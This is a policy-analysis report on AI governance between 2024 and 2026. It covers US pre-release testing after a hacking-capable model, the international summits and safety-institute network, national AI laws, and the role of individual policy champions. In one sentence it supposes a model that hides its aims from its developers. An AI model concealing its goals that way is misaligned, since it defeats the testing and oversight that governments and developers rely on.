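OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so the June scheme is voluntary in name only. That seems fair for Anthropic and OpenAI but is less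 clear for other companies. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still urging Meta to join the reviews on 24 June. There is no sign that it had punished Meta for staying out.

The request to OpenAI suggests that worry about the models themselves was at least part of the reason, although some observers suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

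### The framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials until the start of August to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not, and many observers had expected it to be published. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials discussed the framework's contents with invited companies.

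The framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, so a government could not recall one as it had recalled Fable. The exemption would matter a lot if cheap open models became good at hacking. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, had staff at the August meetings, but that doesn't show that the company obtained the exemption.

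In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, or whether a company in the scheme could still share a model with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

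### Weighing the explanations

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos best explains the timing. The administration had spent about 15 months loosening federal AI rules and attacking state ones, but within weeks of the announcement officials had met the banks, consulted technology companies and started work on an order. The danger alone doesn't explain their behaviour, and Anthropic's decision to publicise it may have mattered nearly as much. Kahn notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, yet officials paid less attention to who was getting access to it.

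Sacks's departure probably made the change easier without causing it, but its effect is harder to judge because he left his post only shortly before Mythos appeared. If he had still been running AI policy from inside the White House, he might have stopped the draft order long before anyone planned a ceremony. From outside, he could still attend briefings and phone the president, but he could only delay the order.

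The security agencies' interests help explain the order's form. An intelligence agency now uses classified tests to decide which commercial models the order covers, and it measures only one risk, which such agencies already work on. They presumably wanted this kind of access before April, so their interests do less to explain the timing of the change.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the 90-day version of the order, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing AI developers, lobbied against it. According to WIRED, Trump approved the final order once he felt that enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

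Public opinion was probably a weaker influence. In a May poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters also wrote to the president to ask for mandatory testing, but he cancelled the signing days later. Voters may have had more influence on the September Accord, which came just before the midterms.

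The Verge also credited new AI rules in other countries. There is little evidence for this, and the June order doesn't mention those rules. Only one anonymous source said that Bessent wanted to discuss a similar framework with China, and that those talks had to wait until the administration had settled its own policy.

### What party alone would have predicted

Suppose a planner had known in January 2025 only that a Republican, Donald Trump, would be president until 2029. The planner would probably have ruled out federal pre-release testing for all four years, a prediction that would have held for a little over a year. Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and his party's coalition included both Musk and Bannon, who wanted opposite things from him.

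Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded in May that AI policy depended on whoever had spoken to the president last. The following week's events suggest that they overstated this. Sacks and his allies won on 21 May, but the order came back almost unchanged because the models that had worried officials still existed.

The president's party still affected the details. A Democratic president would probably have responded to Mythos too, perhaps through the Commerce Department and with published rules. Because the June order is an executive order, like Biden's, the next president could revoke it in a day or, as Sacks feared, try to make testing compulsory.

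The episode also creates a problem for scenario matrices, in which planners often treat technical and political variables as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that models with dangerous hacking abilities will exist by some date and a 50% chance that the government will be testing models by then. If the two are independent, the chance of dangerous models without testing is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Now suppose that dangerous models raise the chance of testing from 20% to 80%. The overall chance of testing is still 50%, but the chance of dangerous models without testing falls to 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

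A planner shouldn't count on every danger to prompt a return to testing. Mythos alarmed officials because its abilities were easy to demonstrate and threatened banks, and they responded with a test for hacking. Officials might get no such warning about a model that hid its aims from its developers.

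## How did changes of government outside the United States affect the international safety agenda?

Six of the eleven leaders whose governments joined the Seoul Declaration in May 2024 had left office within a year, but this turnover explains only part of what happened to the international safety agenda. South Korea's AI law still came into force after the country's president was removed, while the European Union delayed parts of its law under the same Commission president who had proposed it.

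### Who is left from Seoul?

Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Rishi Sunak of Britain hosted the online leaders' session that produced the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, whose leaders affirmed a "common dedication" to cooperating on AI. The declaration has no legal force. In the table, the leader listed for France is its president, and the leader listed for the EU is the president of the European Commission.

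| Government | Leader in May 2024 | Left office | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Rishi Sunak | 5 July 2024 | Lost a general election |
| **Japan** | Fumio Kishida | 1 October 2024 | Chose not to run again for party leader |
| **United States** | Joe Biden | 20 January 2025 | Withdrew from the race, and his party lost |
| **Canada** | Justin Trudeau | 14 March 2025 | Resigned under pressure from his party |
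| **South Korea** | Yoon Suk Yeol | 4 April 2025 | Constitutional Court removed him after he had declared martial law |
| **Germany** | Olaf Scholz | 6 May 2025 | Coalition collapsed, and he lost an early election |
| **Australia** | Anthony Albanese | Still in office | Won re-election in May 2025 |
| **France** | Emmanuel Macron | Still in office | Term ends in May 2027 |
| **Italy** | Giorgia Meloni | Still in office | No national election since |
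| **Singapore** | Lawrence Wong | Still in office | Won an election in May 2025 |
| **European Union** | Ursula von der Leyen | Still in office | Began a second term in December 2024 |

Five of the eleven leaders were still in office on the first anniversary, and the same five appear to be in office in December 2026. If France were counted by its prime minister, seven of the eleven would have left office in the first year.

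Kishida, Trudeau and Yoon all left office without an election, so a calendar of national votes would have missed half of the six departures. Party control changed less often than leadership. It changed in Britain, the United States, Germany and South Korea, but not in Canada or Japan.

Some of the successors have also left office. Shigeru Ishiba lasted about a year in Japan. In Britain, Keir Starmer resigned two years after winning a landslide, and Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July 2026 without a general election. *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* (Lawless, 2026) describes Burnham as acutely aware of the rapid turnover of prime ministers.

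The eleven offices have changed hands at least eight times in just over two and a half years. That is about 28 combined years in office, or roughly one change every three and a half years. The sample is small and 2024 had unusually many elections, so the long-run rate could well be lower.

### From "safety" to "impact"

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series of AI summits, and the series moved away from safety as it grew. The table lists each summit's main theme and who supported its closing statement.

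| Summit | Theme | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major participant refused |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China signed neither text |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Action, especially AI in the public interest | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
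| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Impact, especially on development | More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No major power appears to have refused |
| **Geneva, 2027** | Not yet clear | Switzerland plans to host | |

The ministers at Seoul included those from Australia, India, Kenya, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). They also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, but the Paris statement contained none. That was probably the agenda's most concrete loss, because agreed thresholds would have given governments a standard to hold companies to.

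Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. He told the other leaders he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned them against excessive regulation, criticised European rules on technology companies, and cautioned against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, but gave a different reason. Its officials said the statement contained too little about global governance in practice and about national security.

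The shift away from the safety agenda began well before that speech, when the French organisers chose their theme. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, already mentions an "AI Action Summit" to be held in France, eight months before Trump returned to office. Macron led France throughout, and he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI during the week of the summit. Economic ambition explains the new theme better than turnover does.

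Vance's speech in Paris changed what other governments could expect from Washington. Under Biden, American officials had helped build the institutions of the safety agenda. After the speech, any government that wanted American participation had reason to avoid the word "safety". A year later the United States was willing to sign the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mainly about access to AI and its benefits. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

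### The network of institutes changes its name

The most durable product of the Seoul summit was a network of government testing bodies. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the idea in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), and officials launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, so the participants knew that the American hosts would soon serve under a different president.

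In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks of advanced systems, and suggest solutions. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

A little over a year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a "re-focus" on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Ministers now justified the work mainly by saying that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described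 the change as the latest of several rebrandings. Britain had renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States had renamed AISI in June.

The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and it had finished its first joint guidance, for outside organisations that test AI models. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should define what a test is for before choosing benchmarks, keep their settings and scoring comparable, work hard enough to draw out what a model can really do, and keep proper logs. The guidance builds on a document by NIST, the American agency that houses CAISI.

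This guidance is useful for reliable testing. If a British and a Japanese team test the same model with different settings, a government can't tell whether the model or the method caused a difference in the results. But the guidance doesn't cover what to do about a bad result. The network is only partly "working as intended", because it still does technical work but its founding aim of suggesting solutions has faded.

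Changes of leader are a poor explanation for the network's new name. If the president is counted as France's leader, five of the ten members changed leaders between the Seoul summit and the San Diego meeting: Britain, Japan, the United States, Canada and South Korea. Canada kept "safety" in the name of its institute under a new leader, and Singapore did so under the same one. A wish to keep the United States in the network is a more likely reason, although no member appears to have given it.

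Having ten members may protect the network against a reversal in any one of them, but the protection is weaker if they all adjust to the same large member. Still, when the American government changed its priorities and the network lost its first chair, Britain was able to take over the coordination, whereas an institute in one country would have had nobody to pass the work to.

### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

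Trump's government still opposes global rules for AI, but it made several small agreements with China in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

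The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to "AI" throughout.

Trump sounded unenthusiastic on 26 September, when he told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared fears about AI to what he called the global warming hoax. He said of working with China, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

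Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the president in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what the safety institutes were founded to do. Nine days later, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

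Bessent then said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major military actions, which would exclude many decisions. There doesn't seem to be a published text that would settle which decisions the agreement covers.

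Biden had taken similar steps. His officials held talks on AI risk with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, and that November he and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump has therefore returned to a Biden policy, as he did with pre-release testing, and has perhaps extended it. Both presidents' agreements with China share the weakness that either side can stop communicating.

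### The United Kingdom: a promised law that never came

In Britain, the change of government at first led to more ambitious plans for AI regulation. Sunak's government had founded the AI Safety Institute and relied on voluntary agreements with companies. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's programme that month restated this aim more vaguely and did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a law would make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an independent body.

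No such bill appears to have reached Parliament by December 2026. The institute is still part of a government department, with no statute of its own, and companies still volunteer their models for it to test.

On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The speech is unlikely to have caused the change, because civil servants could hardly have prepared it in three days. But Trump had won the US election three months earlier, and the institute's new focus suited his government well.

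British press reports that month also linked the bill's delay to ministers' wish to stay close to Washington. Economic worries favoured delay too, and Starmer's January 2025 action plan had treated AI mainly as a source of growth. A separate dispute over copyright made any AI bill harder to pass. It is hard to say how much each factor mattered. None involved a change of government in Britain, since the ministers who shelved the promise belonged to the party that had made it.

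The next change of leader has altered little so far. On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later the AI Security Institute explained its part in this work in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped that voluntary practices could later become formal technical standards.

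According to the same post, the reason to act is that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some dangers now appear during development, before any pre-release test. A law requiring tests before release, roughly what Labour had in mind in 2024, would have addressed those dangers too late.

Britain's institute has now worked under three prime ministers from two parties. It has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, and it coordinates the international network. A planner whose goal was a government institute that tests frontier models would be content with this result, but Labour's victory has not produced a legal duty to submit models for testing.

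### Canada: a bill that lapsed

Canada is the only one of the four cases in which turnover ended a measure directly. Trudeau's government had introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have placed duties on the makers and operators of "high-impact" AI systems, but left much of the detail to later regulations. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament until March. Under Canadian procedure, the suspension ended every government bill that had not passed, including the one containing the act.

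By then, the bill had spent more than a year in a House of Commons committee, and critics in industry and civil society wanted it rewritten. Even if Trudeau had stayed, it might not have passed before the election due in 2025.

Mark Carney, who became Canada's prime minister in March 2025 and won an election in April, could have reintroduced the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He appointed the country's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June that the government would put less weight on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits. Parliament does not appear to have passed a replacement.

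Trudeau's resignation therefore explains when the bill died. Economic worry seems the best explanation for why nobody revived it, since Canada was in a trade conflict with the United States, its largest customer. American pressure probably contributed too, as Carney dropped a tax on large technology companies that same June to keep trade talks going. But Washington had publicly demanded an end to the tax, and it made no comparable public demand about the AI bill.

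The Canadian AI Safety Institute survived Trudeau's departure, which came four months after his government founded it in November 2024. It has no statutory basis, but it kept its name and its place in the international network. In July 2026 it published an argument that evaluators should be as transparent as they safely can. In October, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety science. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) recommits the two institutes to working together, with more sharing of sensitive information and possibly staff exchanges and joint evaluations.

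That technical agreement between two small offices first appeared when Sunak and Trudeau were in office, and the governments of Burnham and Carney renewed it. It outlasted two changes of prime minister in Britain and one in Canada, though "security" replaced "safety" in its title.

Carney's position had also moved by then. In September 2026 he signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations, and Solomon brought together ministers from like-minded countries to discuss AI safety. Both had turned away from warnings in 2025 and were now issuing them, with no election in between. The most plausible reason is new evidence about what models could do, since the Canadian, British and other allied cyber agencies had jointly warned organisations about AI-assisted attacks that June.

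### South Korea: a law that outlasted its president

South Korea had the most dramatic turnover of the eleven. Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. Twelve days later the assembly passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of the 264 members who took part voting in favour. An acting president's government promulgated it in January 2025. Yoon lost office in April, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election in June. The act came into force on 22 January 2026.

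It is a binding statute that combines support for the industry with duties such as labelling AI-generated content and managing risks in "high-impact" systems like those used in health care. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the figure from Biden's revoked order, must also assess and reduce safety risks if their models meet other conditions. Officials reportedly expected few models, if any, to qualify at first.

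The law survived when the president was removed and his opponents took power. Lee's party already held a majority in the assembly and had voted for it. He had nothing to gain by repealing it, and its industrial half suited his aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. A planner who knew only that the government would change hands might have expected the law to fail.

Turnover had little visible effect on the text of South Korea's AI act. Economic worry had more effect on how officials applied it. Korean start-ups complained that they weren't ready, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), so the government gives up very little money by waiting, but the delay means nobody yet knows how firmly it will enforce the law. American officials and companies objected to Korean rules for online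 platforms throughout this period, but their pressure does not seem to have changed the AI act's main duties.

Seoul also hosted the institute network's meeting in July 2026, two years after Yoon had hosted the summit there.

### The European Union: delay without turnover

The EU's AI Act, a regulation directly binding in all member states, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it covers many more models. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has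 been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The delays affect another part of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. It moved the start of the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the start of those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

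The part of the AI Act closest to the 2023 safety agenda has stayed on schedule, while the rules for high-risk uses have been delayed by sixteen months, or by twelve for AI inside regulated products. Someone who judged the Act by headlines about the omnibus could easily believe the opposite.

Von der Leyen led both the Commission that proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the one that proposed the delays, so a change of Commission president cannot explain the shift. Other turnover may have contributed a little. The European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right, which made it easier to find a majority for lighter rules. In November 2025, Germany's new chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for a delay to the high-risk rules, but so did Emmanuel Macron, who was already France's president when the act was proposed.

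Economic worry was older and probably stronger. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in September 2024 that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its rules. The bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems were also late, so companies would have had to comply without knowing how.

American pressure is the hardest cause to measure. Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he disliked, and the Commission denied that this had influenced it. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. But the announcement was part of an annual programme that officials had been drafting for weeks, and member states had been deadlocked on the proposal for even longer. If Washington had been the main cause, the natural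 target would have been the rules for general-purpose models, because most of the companies they cover are American, but the Commission left those rules alone.

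## How much do AI governance initiatives depend on individual politicians and officials?

AI governance initiatives seem to depend heavily on the backing of an individual politician or official in their first year or two, and much less once they have money, staff or a law. Britain's AI testing institute, which Rishi Sunak founded, is still running more than two years after he left office. Mitt Romney's plan to license advanced AI models in the United States made no progress after he retired from the Senate. Policies can also change while the same leader stays in office, as happened in Brussels.

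### What a champion provides

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) points out that governments have more problems than they have time to deal with, so most subjects never reach the agenda. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a White House chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead. Someone senior has to keep raising a slower-moving problem or it will be forgotten. Ball also noticed that agencies carry out the parts of an executive order that have deadlines, and that a scheduled presidential speech works even better.

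An official can champion an initiative effectively without a senior title. Ball worked in the White House science office, which had perhaps 30 staff, no funds to distribute and no power to give agencies orders. But he was in charge of drafting the plan, so when two agencies wanted conflicting changes, he chose between them.

Small technical offices also need someone to defend their budgets. Few voters would notice if a testing institute closed, so closing one is an easy way to save money unless a minister objects. Ball describes a similar need for "top cover," meaning someone who can call the chief of staff when an agency blocks a project and the staff can't settle it themselves. Only a few people can bring governments together. A prime minister, for example, can invite other heads of government to a summit and expect some of them to come.

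The same personal connection can hurt an initiative later. A successor gets little credit for a rival's project and may prefer to start a new one. For example, Trump's officials rescinded Biden's order on building AI data centres on federal land and wrote their own, which relied less on such land. Ball had a practical reason for this, since he didn't think a lack of land was holding construction back. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a successor objects to a policy or only to the person who introduced it.

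### Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs

Political scientists call people like this policy entrepreneurs. John Kingdon popularised the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about how subjects reach the US government's agenda. He defined them by their willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a later return. They can work inside or outside government, so the term is broader than "champion" and could cover a campaigner or a researcher.

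In Kingdon's account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Sometimes a crisis or a new government opens a "policy window", and a prepared policy entrepreneur can attach a proposal to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve. Early 2023 fits this account fairly well. ChatGPT had made advanced AI a public concern, researchers already had ideas about testing models, and Sunak wanted an issue on which Britain could lead.

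How much a policy entrepreneur matters may depend on the size of the political system. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) argues that entrepreneurs in large systems have to wait for favorable conditions, while those in small systems have some chance of creating them. On this view, one person should matter less in Congress than in a state legislature or a new government office.

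### The founders of the British and American institutes

In April 2023 Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge in June and reported directly to the prime minister. Sunak also announced that month that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, and he later defended inviting China when critics in his own party objected. At Bletchley Park in November he turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. His government promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding for the rest of the decade if it could show it still needed the money.

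Sunak called an election the day after he co-hosted the Seoul leaders' session, and he was out of office six weeks later. The new Labour government was willing to cancel his AI projects. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of promised computing investment, saying the money had never been budgeted. This included a supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived the following year. But it kept the AI Safety Institute, which by then had a working budget and researchers from leading AI companies, and which Labour had promised in opposition to strengthen. The summits also continued, but each new host chose its own theme, so no successor to Sunak could keep them focused on safety.

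Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, announced the American institute at the Bletchley summit. She appointed its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support it. She also hosted the first meeting of the international network, two months before she left office.

Raimondo's institute came fairly close to being authorised in statute. In April 2024 two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have done this (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, press release, 2024), but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. Her successor, Howard Lutnick, was therefore free to change the institute's mission. The institute continued after Raimondo left, but with fewer of her aims intact.

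### Two state legislators who ran for Congress

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 in California. In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected him to Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House of Representatives, although Pelosi had endorsed his rival, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded while trailing 44.5% to 55.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

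Wiener's move to Washington won't end SB 53, since repealing it would take another act of the legislature. But only legislators can update its definition of a frontier model, and Wiener and Governor Newsom both leave state office in January 2027. If nobody else takes up the issue, the law could stay in force for years with a compute threshold that no longer covers the right models.

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. His campaign became a fight between two parts of the AI industry. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, found that the group Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting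 him, and an Anthropic investor had pledged another $3.5 million. Bores had argued that his race would show other politicians what happens when they take on AI, according to the summary of his article in The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026). He lost the primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

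I don't think this result shows that regulating AI ends careers, though a nervous legislator might conclude that it does. Bores faced several other candidates, and his supporters in the industry had spent more than his opponents in the industry.

If anything, the November results suggest the opposite. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI industry super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) lost. Public First, a rival group that favours regulation, called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign, but Republicans in general did badly in the election.

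Bores's defeat did not change the RAISE Act, which comes into force the day after his current Assembly term ends.

### A senator who retired

Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, took up extreme AI risks after announcing that he would retire. In April 2024, he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework covering biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) describes it as the first congressional framework devoted only to extreme AI risks.

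The plan was stricter than anything Biden had ordered. Developers would have had to notify a federal oversight body before training a frontier model and get a licence from it before release. But according to AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, the body's licensing decisions would consider only whether a model had sufficient safeguards against those four threats.

Two months later, Romney was still complaining that the United States had taken no regulatory action against such dangers (Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024)). The senators, now joined by Maggie Hassan, didn't turn the framework into a bill until December. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office inside the Commerce Department (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*).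 Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "bipartisan launchpad for action next Congress" (ARI's *Senators intro bipartisan AI bill to mitigate existential risks*).

About two weeks later, the Congress ended, the bill lapsed and Romney left the Senate. His four co-sponsors stayed, but none appears to have reintroduced it.

### What carried initiatives past their champions

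The table sorts the cases by the kinds of support each initiative had when its champion left or, for the two state laws, has now.

| Initiative | Statute | Own budget | Expert staff | Outside users | Backer in another party | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK institute (Sunak)** | No | Yes | Yes | AI companies and other governments | Labour ministers | Still tests models, with a narrower focus |
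| **Summit series (Sunak)** | No | Each host pays | No | Host governments | Foreign leaders | Continues, with other themes |
| **US institute (Raimondo)** | No | Small | A few | AI companies | Lutnick and some in Congress | Still tests models, no longer publishes |
| **State laws (Wiener, Bores)** | Yes | Fees in New York | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | In force in California, due in New York |
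| **Licensing plan (Romney)** | No | No | No | No | Two Democrats and an independent | Lapsed |

Money and staff seem to have mattered most so far. Neither institute had a statutory basis, but both had staff who kept working after their champion left. Romney's plan had supporters in both parties but nobody whose job was to keep it going. A second champion in another party therefore doesn't seem to be enough, although it may have helped both institutes.

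AI companies wanted a government body to test AI models, which gave Lutnick a reason to keep one, but they had no comparable reason to defend Raimondo's broader aims.

A statute should be the strongest support for an initiative after its sponsor leaves the legislature, but these cases can't yet confirm that because Wiener and Bores were still in their state legislatures through 2026.

These cases are too few to separate the causes. An initiative that many people want tends to attract money, staff and allies, so its budget may reflect its strength more than cause it. The sample is also skewed, because initiatives that end early seldom leave a record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start 100 initiatives and 20 outlast their champions. If researchers hear about all 20 survivors but only 8 of the 80 failures, they will think the survival rate is 71% (20 of 28) rather than 20%.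 Romney's plan is on record because he was a famous senator whose colleagues issued press releases. A civil servant who proposed a testing team and then changed jobs would probably have left no record.

### Would somebody else have done it?

One reply is that champions are interchangeable when demand for AI governance is strong enough, and there is decent evidence for this. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing advanced AI in September 2023, before Romney did, and in 2025 they introduced a bill to require federal evaluation. Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws without either Wiener or Bores. Trump's officials returned to pre-release testing in 2026, after Biden and Raimondo had left office, although David Sacks delayed them with a phone call.

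But Illinois legislators could work from two existing laws, which is much easier than writing the first one. Wiener had to start again after a veto, and another Californian senator might not have done so. Without Sunak, some government would probably still have founded a testing institute after ChatGPT, but I doubt that the institute would have had £100 million within months.

Replacement policies also take time to appear. More than sixteen months passed between the end of Biden's order and Trump's order on testing. A gap that long matters much more if advanced AI arrives soon than if it is decades away.

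### When the champion becomes the issue

A well-known champion can also turn a technical question into a partisan one. The political scientist Frances Lee found in 2008 that US senators split more along party lines over subjects a president had taken up, even ones that did not usually divide the parties. This may have happened to Biden's AI order, since Trump campaigned against it but later brought back a form of testing under his own name.

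Support from a member of the other party doesn't always protect an initiative when the administration changes. Mitt Romney was a Republican, but he had voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials, so his support probably had little influence on the incoming administration.

State politics shows less sign of a partisan split. The AI industry's money was divided in Bores's race, which was a Democratic primary, and the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously during that campaign. Wiener could make the issue more partisan if he becomes the best-known supporter of AI regulation in Congress, since a San Francisco Democrat is an easy target for Republicans. A less prominent sponsor would draw less opposition but might struggle to get a bill onto the floor.

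## Which kinds of policy usually survive a change of government?

In the United States, policies based on a statute tend to outlast those based on a president's decision, and most policies are at greater risk once the other party takes over. Political scientists have measured this for agencies, programmes, executive orders and international agreements. But legal form is only a rough guide to which policies survive. A budget-office memo on AI and a set of AI export rules both came through the 2025 change of president fairly well, though neither had a strong legal form.

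### Agencies and programmes

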